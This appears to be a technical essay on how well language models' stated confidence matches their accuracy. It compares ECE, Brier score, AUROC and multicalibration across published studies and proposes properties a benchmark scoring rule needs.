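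Scale Labs considers the high calibration errors and low accuracy in early results strong evidence that the models were making up answers. For the models used to filter questions, some of the error must come from the filtering. Filtering should affect newer models less, though they may still make some of the same mistakes.

### Average confidence and accuracy

Scale Labs says that a well-calibrated model "should exhibit an average confidence similar to its accuracy", such as 50% confidence with 50% accuracy. Some very badly calibrated models also meet this condition. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of the questions but gets only 10% of them right, and states 10% confidence on the other half but gets 90% of them right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 50%.

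Van Calster and colleagues call this condition mean calibration, the weakest level in their hierarchy. The exam's actual score is stricter because it compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The model in the example would have a calibration error of 80 points.

A developer could still get a calibration error close to 0 with the base-rate strategy, because the leaderboard covers only the public questions, and anyone can measure a model's accuracy on those beforehand. The leaderboard gives neither the Brier score nor AUROC, so readers could not use it to detect this strategy. They also cannot tell from it whether the second-ranked model separates its correct answers from its wrong ones better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has almost the same accuracy but a much higher calibration error.

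### A calibrator that barely beats the base rate

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives all three measures for AI agents on 500 questions from the exam. These agents are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search. The underlying models, such as GPT-4.1, are now old.

Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text it wrote at each step, rather than the agent's stated confidence. It summarises these in 48 features, such as how the probabilities change between steps, how much they fluctuate within a step and how high they are at the end. A logistic regression converts the features into a probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers fitted it to runs that a language model had marked as successes or failures, and tested it on other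 runs. The version in the table keeps only the most useful features, about eight on this exam.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Average text probability in the last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| Base-rate forecaster, if accuracy is 10% | about 0 | 0.090 | 0.500 |

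A base-rate forecaster might have matched HTC's ECE and Brier score, even though the improvement in both looks dramatic. Its Brier score would also be 0.090 if the agent got 10% of the questions right, and the other figures suggest that the accuracy was close to that. An ECE of 0.031 leaves little room for calibration loss, and an AUROC of 0.644 suggests that resolution was also small. By Murphy's decomposition, the base-rate forecaster's Brier score must then be close to HTC's.

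HTC does have some discrimination, but its AUROC is only 0.03 higher than that of the agent's stated confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted HTC to a different exam, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the answers as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.504. Most of the earlier low ECE therefore came from fitting the method to questions with the same success rate.

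HTC was more useful on other benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.655 for stated confidence to 0.752 and lowered the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.140. On mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.816. Of the eight benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam had the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC, which means HTC was worst there at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A reader who looked only at ECE would think HTC worked best on that benchmark.

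The researchers also trained a general version of HTC on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which has tasks for AI assistants. They emphasise that its ECE of 0.118 was the best on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA. But the general version had a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). A base-rate forecaster would have a better Brier score than 0.245 unless the agent's accuracy was between about 43% and 57%.

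### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

An agent can state its confidence in each step as well as in the final result. If a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong probability of success, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

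Suppose a task has two steps, and the same toss of a fair coin decides both. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. In the other, the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each step is calibrated in both versions.

| Version | Confidence in each step | Product | Actual chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed on heads | 50% | 25% | 50% |
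| First succeeds on heads, second on tails | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The product would be correct if the second number were the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first step succeeded. That chance is 100% in the first version and 0% in the second. Step calibration gives only the second step's average success rate over all runs, including those in which the first step failed.

The possible error from multiplying confidences grows with the number of steps. If a task has 20 steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 95%, the product is 36%. But the true chance of success could be as high as 95%, if the steps always fail together, or as low as 0%, if exactly one step fails in every run.

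Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as successful if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the language model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them would succeed, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Successful steps tended to occur in the same runs, as in the first version of the coin example.

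Overconfidence at single steps can matter more than dependence between steps. In another experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 for single answers, but 0.36–0.53 for whole chains when their confidence was calculated by multiplying the model's stated confidences. In the one set of chains with measurably related errors, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of dependence.

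Multiplying the step confidences also gives the wrong answer for agents that can recover from a failed step, because the task may still succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) instead tried the last, average or lowest step confidence as the confidence for the whole task. In the coin example, all three would be 50%, which is right for the first version and wrong for the second.

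The choice also affects which method looks best. On ALFWorld, one method kept the agent's earlier doubts in its memory, while another also made the agent reconsider doubtful steps. The first method had the lower ECE when calculated from the last step's confidence (0.109 against 0.174), but the second had the lower ECE when calculated from the lowest confidence of any step (0.093 against 0.104).

### Stated confidence compared with a step counter

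A more direct approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues did this with four language models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require information from several documents, with a limit of six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

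The researchers compared the stated confidences with a forecast that used only the number of steps taken so far. They fitted this forecast to other runs, so the forecast at step 30, for example, was based on how often other runs that reached step 30 succeeded. The table compares these two sets of forecasts with a third, the stated confidences after isotonic recalibration. Each step of each run counts as one forecast of the final result.

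| Model and task | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
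| | Recalibrated | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, the step number scored better than stated confidence on all three measures. The step number is informative because successful runs end early and failing runs continue to the limit. Qwen3.5-9B took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest.

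On HotpotQA, most of Qwen2.5-32B's runs had exactly three steps, so the step number gave little information. Stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number but a worse ECE and Brier score, and all three differences could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence clearly had better discrimination than the step number. However, its ECE was 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly. Whether stated confidence is more informative than the step number therefore depends on the model and the task.

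Llama's recalibrated confidence has the lowest ECE in the table, but it is essentially a base-rate forecast. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, which means it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, so the best fit to this backwards ranking was a nearly flat line. Only 11% of the steps belonged to successful runs, because failing runs are longer. A constant forecast of 11% has a Brier score of 0.098, the same as the recalibrated confidence.

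The overall ECE also hides errors that change during a run. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of success were 12 percentage points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. All four models were more overconfident late in the run than early on. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts reduced its overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. A user deciding whether to stop a long run would therefore get the least reliable forecasts near the end.

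In the household tasks, both models' confidence in single steps was too low on average at each of the 50 step numbers, even when their forecasts for the whole task were much too high. But their confidence was high at the steps where they first went wrong. Qwen3.5-9B was 86% confident on average in its first mistaken action, and only 10% of the runs with such a mistake succeeded.

### Training models on calibration rewards

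Some developers train calibration directly, by rewarding a model when its stated confidence is close to the outcome. *CALIBER* compares several ways to do this. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some results for the larger model and, for comparison, the Brier score of a base-rate forecaster at the same accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | AUROC |
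|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.139 | 0.528 |
| CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.797 |

The three methods with calibration rewards have almost the same ECE, but CoCA-lite has practically no discrimination. With this method, the model states its confidence before any reasoning, and it appears to give nearly every question the same confidence, about 80%. On other test sets, its accuracy was 62% (TriviaQA), 61% (GPQA) and 5% (SimpleQA), with ECEs of 0.183, 0.190 and 0.756. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 80% in all three cases, which is consistent with a constant confidence of 80%, as are the Brier scores.

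This was a failure of training, because the reward favoured confidence that varied by question. CoCA-lite rewards stated confidence for being close to the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, so stating that rate for each question would get a higher reward than always stating the overall average.

In the CALIBER method, a model gives its confidence before and after reasoning. In early experiments, the initial confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. This can happen because reinforcement learning compares the total rewards of different attempts at the same question. If the model gives nearly the same initial confidence in every attempt, the reward for that confidence hardly varies, and the rewards for the answer and the later confidence dominate training. The researchers prevented the collapse by training the initial confidence on its own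 for the first 100 steps with the larger model and the first 400 with the smaller one.

With this change, the final confidence had a Brier score well below the base-rate score. The scores on the mathematics test may be slightly better than they should be, because the researchers used the same test to choose which saved version of each model to report. Calibration also depended on the questions. On SimpleQA, where the larger model got 5% of the answers right, its ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.399, although its AUROC was still 0.673.

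## Does requiring calibration within many groups close the gap?

A system can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about some kinds of question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, found that English-centred models such as LLaMA3 were calibrated only in English. One remedy is to require calibration within each language, subject or other group. Multicalibration requires this for a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

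### What multicalibration requires

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced calibration within many groups to prevent a form of discrimination. In one example, a lender predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of a poor community are unlikely to repay on average, so the lender gives all of them the same low probability. If that probability matches the community's true repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. The paper's solution is to also require calibration within smaller groups, such as the creditworthy members of the community, as long as the lender's data can identify them.

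A system is perfectly multicalibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c, x in g) = c

for every group g on a list and every confidence c that the system uses in that group. Practical versions allow a small error. If the only group on the list contains all inputs, this is ordinary calibration. If every input is also a group of its own, confidence must equal q(x) for each one. Useful lists lie between these extremes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest all the groups that a simple computation can pick out, such as every combination of four attributes.

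### How the algorithm works

Recalibrating each group separately doesn't work when groups overlap. A question can be about mathematics and also need only high-school knowledge, so a correction for one of these groups changes the confidences in the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a loop instead:

1. Look for a group and a confidence value where accuracy differs from confidence by more than a set tolerance, ignoring combinations with very few inputs.
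2. Shift the confidence of those inputs by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such combination is left.

System A gives a confidence of 0.7 to all 400 sums and all 600 coin tosses. If "sums" and "coin tosses" are both on the list of groups, correcting the confidence for each group turns system A into system C, whose confidences are all correct.

| Stage | Confidence on sums | Confidence on coin tosses | Brier score |
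|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| After correcting the sums | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.174 |
| After correcting the coin tosses | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.150 |

The loop must stop because every correction lowers the Brier score. Suppose a share w of all inputs belong to the group and have confidence c, but their accuracy is a. Changing c to a lowers their average squared error by (c − a)², according to the decomposition of the Brier score, so the overall score falls by w(c − a)². For system A, the two corrections lower the score by 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 and 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, which add up to its entire grouping loss of 0.06. The Brier score is at most 1 at the start and cannot be negative, so an algorithm that makes only corrections that lower it by at least 0.001 must stop after at most 1,000 corrections.

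This also means that multicalibration doesn't trade accuracy for fairness, at least when the algorithm uses the true accuracy in each group. With limited data it has to estimate these accuracies, and a correction based on a bad estimate can make the confidences worse.

Now suppose the list contains only "questions with more than ten words" and "questions asked on a Monday", and that 40% of the questions in each group are sums. Accuracy at confidence 0.7 is 70% in both groups, so the loop stops without changing anything. System A is perfectly multicalibrated for this list, but its average gap from q(x) is still 0.24. A group containing most of the sums and only a few of the coin tosses would give a partial improvement, like the regions in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' estimator.

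*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* proves that adding groups can lower the Brier score only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing groups miss or offer a larger correction at some step. Even then, the score may not improve, because the loop always makes the largest correction available and can end with a higher score than it would have reached without the extra groups.

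### How much data it needs

A system can achieve ordinary calibration by stating its base rate every time, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² labelled answers. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 labelled answers for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration.

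With a fixed number of groups, the requirement is again proportional to 1/ε². There are at most 2^k combinations of membership in k groups, and a system can state the average accuracy for each. But ten groups can already produce 1,024 combinations.

The proof that multicalibration needs more data uses a list of groups constructed so that any multicalibrated system's confidence must be close to q(x) on average. Multicalibration does close the gap for that list, but the system needs enough data to learn q(x) itself. For other lists, multicalibration may need less data because the system can still give the same confidence to inputs with very different values of q(x).

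### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same goal in terms of tests. Take a set of inputs and simulate an outcome for each by tossing a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with the stated confidence. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen collection can tell these simulated outcomes from the real ones. For each test T, this means

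|P(T accepts x with its real outcome) − P(T accepts x with its simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

For example, a test might accept a record if the question is a sum and the answer is wrong. System A's real answers never meet this condition. But outcomes simulated from its confidence of 0.7 meet it on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the questions, so system A fails. System A would pass any test that used only the confidence and the outcome, because for such tests indistinguishability is the same as ordinary calibration.

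Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival. The board receives old patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and must determine which kind it received. The standard becomes stricter as the board gets more access to the forecasting program.

| What the board can use | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Patient files and outcomes | Correct average forecast in every group ("multiaccuracy") |
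| Also the forecast for each of these patients | Multicalibration |
| Also forecasts for any other patients it asks about | A stricter standard |
| Also the program's code | The strictest of these standards |

The first two equivalences hold for groups that match the board's tests. For multicalibration, the forecasting program needs to be only moderately more complex than the tests. For the two stricter standards, the size of Dwork and colleagues' program grows exponentially with 1/ε². They prove that, under plausible assumptions, such a steep increase is unavoidable. They see this as scientific support for letting auditors query the algorithms that produce risk scores used in courts, instead of giving them only past predictions.

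Forecasts can satisfy outcome indistinguishability without being true. As with the uniform and split worlds, a forecast of 50% for everyone passes if half of the patients are certain to survive, the rest are certain to die, and no test in the collection can tell which are which.

### When two good forecasters disagree about the same person

Two systems can be multicalibrated for the same list of groups and still give the same person very different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use such disagreements to improve the forecasts:

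1. Find the inputs on which the two forecasts differ substantially. Separate those where one forecaster gives the higher number from those where the other does, and take the larger group.
2. Measure how often the event happens in that group. The forecasters predict different averages there, so at least one of them must be wrong.
3. Shift the wrong forecaster's numbers so that their average is correct for the group, then repeat.

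System B, for example, gives full confidence to half of the sums and 0.625 to everything else. Suppose system D gives full confidence to the other half of the sums instead, and 0.625 to everything else. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Questions | System B | System D | Share correct | Both after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sums | 1.0 | 0.625 | 100% | 1.0 |
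| The other 200 sums | 0.625 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 600 coin tosses | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | 0.625 |

Each system corrects the other on 200 sums, and both Brier scores fall to 0.159. But both still give the coin tosses a confidence of 0.625, which is wrong. An ordinary calibration check would now reveal this error, because only coin tosses have that confidence. Roth and colleagues guarantee only that the forecasters will agree, not that their probabilities will be correct. For example, two forecasters who both give every input 0.7 have nothing to reconcile, even if 0.7 is wrong for every input.

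Every correction lowers a forecaster's Brier score, so the procedure ends after a limited number of rounds. It needs only a little more data than it takes to measure the average outcome in one group of comparable size, however complex the forecasters are. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension in which the forecasters also come to agree on the best action for each person.

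Two reconciled models may still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues consider a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom the models give different answers. The data do not show which answer is right for him. But because so few people are in his position, an institution could refer them all to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them.

### Results from language models

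Questions to a language model don't come with ready-made groups, such as those based on age or income, so Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) created them in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* by clustering similar questions and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one. They were concerned that a calibrated system could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

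*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (first reported in October 2026) compares two ways to group Qwen3-8B's answers. Topic groups are based on the question, and reasoning groups are based on features of the text the model writes before answering, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. The table gives Brier scores on four sets of questions not used to fit the corrections.

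| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration alone produced 65% to 86% of the total improvement. The groups added a smaller but consistent gain, and reasoning groups did better than topic groups on every set except PopQA. Reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm did not use the topics.

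In earlier tests by Detommaso and colleagues, the gain over ordinary recalibration was much smaller. On MMLU, the average Brier score for four older models was 0.305 before correction and 0.228 after fitting a simple curve to all the answers. The basic multicalibration loop did worse, at 0.252, because it overfitted groups with few answers. A modified version, which used larger groups and stopped when its results on separate data stopped improving, reached 0.225. Even within individual topics, the curve was often nearly as good. For medical questions, the curve reduced the average squared calibration error from 0.062 to 0.0070, and the modified loop reduced it to 0.0064.

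*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested multicalibration on computer code, with groups based on the problem's complexity, the code's length and the programming language. The models were recent ones, including Qwen3 Coder and GPT-OSS, and the measure was the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a base-rate forecaster and 1 for a perfect one. Multicalibration raised the score by 0.37 over ordinary calibration and by 1.03 over the models' raw probabilities. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the raw probabilities in the second comparison must have scored below 0, which is worse than the base rate.

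Better information about each answer can help more than calibrating within groups. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used the same data set and estimated correctness from a model's internal activity. These estimates had a significantly higher skill score than the best multicalibration method.

### When ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models that were already calibrated tended to be multicalibrated too. Multicalibration post-processing helped poorly calibrated models, but ordinary recalibration sometimes worked just as well. Because multicalibration post-processing needs its own labelled data, the comparison let models without it use those examples for training instead. They ran 40,000 experiments on eight data sets with ten models, the largest of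 which had 90 million parameters, so the results may not apply to today's much larger language models.

Training can have this effect because it also lowers a loss such as the Brier score. If shifting the confidence in some simple group would lower the loss, a sufficiently flexible model can learn that shift. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) studies this connection mathematically. But ordinary training is not always enough. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), the original model had a higher multicalibration error than the corrected models on every data set but one, where there was little to correct.

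Multicalibration is also used outside research. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that finds groups without needing a list of them and is part of hundreds of models at Meta. They say earlier methods had seen little use in industry.

Calibrating within smaller groups helps only when each group has enough data. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* examined over 24 million interactions in which programmers accepted or rejected a model's suggestions. One correction for all users did not consistently make the model's confidence more useful, but a separate correction for each user could help if that user had provided enough data.

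### Does the choice of groups decide the result?

With only one outcome for each input, no test can establish that a confidence equals q(x). Multicalibration is attractive because evaluators can check it against data. Someone who examines only the chosen groups would find no evidence against multicalibrated forecasts. Dwork and colleagues have stricter standards, and a second independent outcome for each input would let evaluators measure the gap directly. But multicalibration requires neither access to the forecasting program nor repeated outcomes.

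One objection is that the result depends on which groups are on the list. After the researchers multicalibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic, its computer security answers in the 70–80% confidence range looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

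Some important groups are easy to overlook. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that methods with excellent calibration on questions with one correct answer failed when the test also included questions with several. Methods based on agreement between sampled answers treat a model as unsure when it alternates between correct answers. Grouping questions by subject would not isolate those with several correct answers, because they can occur in any subject.

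The objection is right about any particular list of groups, but the list can be extended. A critic who suspects an error can propose a new group, and Roth and colleagues' method creates one automatically from a competing forecast. Nobody therefore has to choose a single class for each person, although the reference class problem remains unsolved. The remaining errors are those that no proposed group or competing forecast has revealed, and their size is unknown.

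Requiring calibration within more groups also cannot make one set of forecasts right for every population. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that even the best single predictor for several populations can be better calibrated for some than for others. If patients with the same scan have a 20% risk at one hospital and 40% at another, a forecast based only on the scan must be wrong for at least one hospital. To be right at both, the forecaster would need to know which hospital the scan came from.

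Multicalibration can also be hard to audit when there are too many groups to check one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers collections of groups this large, such as all small decision trees. For some of these collections, an efficient algorithm can build a multicalibrated system, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the multicalibration error of a system someone else built. A regulator would need to estimate that error. A stricter version of multicalibration, which can use a different group at each confidence value, is easier to check because an auditor can search for the worst group at each value separately.

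## How should a benchmark test for per-input correctness probabilities?

A benchmark for per-input correctness probabilities should favour the system whose confidences are closest to q(x). The 400 sums and 600 coin tosses are useful for comparing possible scores, because q(x) is 1.0 for every sum and 0.5 for every toss. System A states 0.7 on every question. System B states 1.0 on half of the sums and 0.625 on everything else. System C states the correct values, 1.0 on sums and 0.5 on tosses. The table adds system E, which distinguishes sums from tosses but states 0.95 on the former and 0.55 on the latter.

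| Criterion | Best value | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap between confidence and q(x) | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| True ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 | 0.1500 | 0.1525 |
| Brier skill score | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Two-bin error, 1,000 random questions | 0 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 | 0.00015 | 0.00073 |
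| Calibrated size ratio | 1 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined | 0.67 |
| AUC-EURO | 1 | 0.771 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

The benchmark should measure the quantity in the first row, but evaluators can rarely calculate it. It ranks the systems C, E, B, A, from best to worst. ECE puts E last, although E's confidences are off by only 0.05 and A's are off by 0.2 or 0.3. AUROC cannot distinguish E from C, because both put the questions in the same order. The Brier score, the skill score and AUC-EURO all rank the four systems correctly.

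### Why proper scoring rules reward detail

The Brier score gives the right order because it differs from the first row by a constant, the irreducible loss, which is the average of q(1 − q). The expected score on each question is therefore lowest when the confidence equals q, and an error on a sum cannot offset an error on a toss. On a toss, A's confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for C's confidence of 0.5.

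The Brier score also reflects the average loss across users with different attitudes to risk. Suppose a user accepts an answer if its confidence is above t, loses t by accepting a wrong answer and loses 1 − t by rejecting a correct one. The average of this loss over all t from 0 to 1 is exactly half the Brier score.

Other proper scoring rules weight errors differently. *BAS* (2026), which proposes a decision-based score for language models, warns that ECE and ranking measures can miss rare but highly overconfident errors. It also contrasts the Brier score, whose penalty is bounded, with log-loss, whose penalty is not. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log-loss. At 99.99%, the penalties are 1.00 and 9.2. If system C made a single mistake in its sums, its log-loss would be infinite. Log-loss therefore suits a benchmark where mistakes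 made with near certainty are disastrous, but one such mistake can dominate the result.

All these rules need answers that are either right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this as a limitation of the Brier score, since many language model answers are only partly correct.

### When the score depends on the questions

C's Brier score of 0.15 comes entirely from the coin tosses. No system could do better on these questions, but C would score 0 on a test of sums alone and 0.25 on a test of tosses alone, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, cites typical Brier scores of 0.15–0.20 for the best human forecasters and 0.12–0.18 for prediction markets. A model that scores 0.15 on other questions might be much better or worse than these forecasters.

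When a system chooses its own answers, the score also depends on how often it is right, and a less accurate system can score better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for questions with four options. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which the benchmark uses as its baseline. This is lower, and therefore better, than system A's 0.21, although A answers 70% of its questions correctly. Because q(1 − q) is highest at q = 0.5, it is easier to predict whether an answer is correct when its chance of being correct is 25% than when it is 70%.

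*ConfidenceBench* has a related loophole in how it scores refusals. It replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse hard questions. But a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly has an expected score of 0.25 if it answers and reports 50% confidence, and 0.1875 if it refuses, where lower is better. Refusing gives a better expected score whenever the model's chance of being correct is between 25% and 75%.

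Adding the share of wrong answers to the Brier score removes both problems. For an honest system the expected total on one question is

(1 − q) + q(1 − q) = 1 − q²,

which always falls as q rises. The total is 0.94 for the random guesser, 0.51 for system A and 0.45 for system C. A model with a 50% chance can expect 0.75 if it answers and 0.94 if it refuses. This is equivalent to the reward with k = 1 that discourages language models from giving wrong answers on purpose. A benchmark could also publish accuracy beside the Brier score, but a ranking by the Brier score alone would still have the loopholes.

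### Comparison with a base-rate forecaster

The Brier skill score compares a system with a forecaster that states the system's overall accuracy, m, on every question:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (m(1 − m)).

For the sums and tosses, m(1 − m) is 0.21. System A and the random guesser both have a skill of 0, so the comparison can detect a strategy of always reporting the base rate, which would get a perfect ECE.

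A positive skill is harder to interpret because the highest possible value depends on the questions. C's 0.29 is the maximum for the sums and tosses. But if a system always got the same 70% of the questions right and the rest wrong, the maximum would be 1, and a skill of 0.29 would mean that its confidence missed most of the difference between the two groups.

A model can also show high skill because a benchmark mixes easy and hard subjects. Suppose half of the questions are in a subject where a model gets 90% right and the other half are in one where it gets 10% right. If the model states 90% for every question in the first subject and 10% for every question in the second, its Brier score is 0.09 and the base-rate score is 0.25, so its skill is 0.64. Within each subject, its skill is 0. Evaluators can check for this by using a stronger baseline, such as the success rate for each subject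 or the number of steps so far in an agent's run. Any remaining skill must come from information the baseline does not use.

Skill scores are also hard to compare between systems whose answers differ in quality. A model that answered everything correctly with full confidence would have an undefined skill score, 0 divided by 0. Skill scores work best for comparing different sources of confidence for the same answers.

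### A calibration measure that does not reward misreporting

The Brier score is not a calibration measure, because a perfectly calibrated system can have a high score however long the test is. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure that shrinks to zero for calibrated systems as the test grows, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and never gives a forecaster a reason to misreport. Their averaged two-bin calibration error is simple to calculate:

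1. Choose a boundary t at random between 0 and 1, and put answers with confidence below t in one bin and the rest in the other.
2. In each bin, add up the differences between confidence and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by N², where N is the number of answers, and average the result over all boundaries.

With y for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula is

error = E_t [ (Σ_{c < t} (c − y))² + (Σ_{c ≥ t} (c − y))² ] / N².

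To see why honesty minimises it, take one bin. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square of the bin's total is

(Σ(c − q))² + Σ q(1 − q).

The first part is the square of the bin's true bias, which is zero if every confidence equals q. The second part comes from chance. Each answer is in exactly one bin, so the chance parts of the two bins add up to the same number however the answers are divided. A forecaster therefore cannot reduce the effect of chance by moving answers between bins, as they can with ECE. Dividing each squared total by the size of its bin, as a squared version of ECE does, would make this possible again.

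The same argument works for any number of bins, but a single bin would detect only a difference between average confidence and accuracy. With a random boundary, two bins are enough to detect every kind of miscalibration. Hartline and colleagues prove that a version with absolute values instead of squares is within a factor of three of a standard measure of the distance to calibration.

In the earlier example of two events with true probabilities of 25% and 75%, a forecaster who says 50% for both gets a better ECE than one who reports the true probabilities. Under the two-bin error, both forecasters average 0.094, so neither scores better than the other.

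### Why it barely rewards discrimination

Systems A, B and C also tie on the sums and tosses, as the two forecasters did. If a test contains exactly 400 sums and 600 tosses and k of the coin calls are correct, all three systems have the same two-bin error, (k − 300)² / 1,000,000, for every possible k.

The errors of A and C differ on average only if the evaluator draws the questions at random, so that the number of sums varies. A's 0.7 is too low for a test with 450 sums, but C's confidences are right for any mix. Hartline and colleagues prove that, when questions are drawn at random, a calibrated system's expected error is its expected Brier score divided by the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, this is 0.00021 for A and 0.00015 for C, a difference of 0.00006. With 100,000 questions, the difference would be a hundred times smaller.

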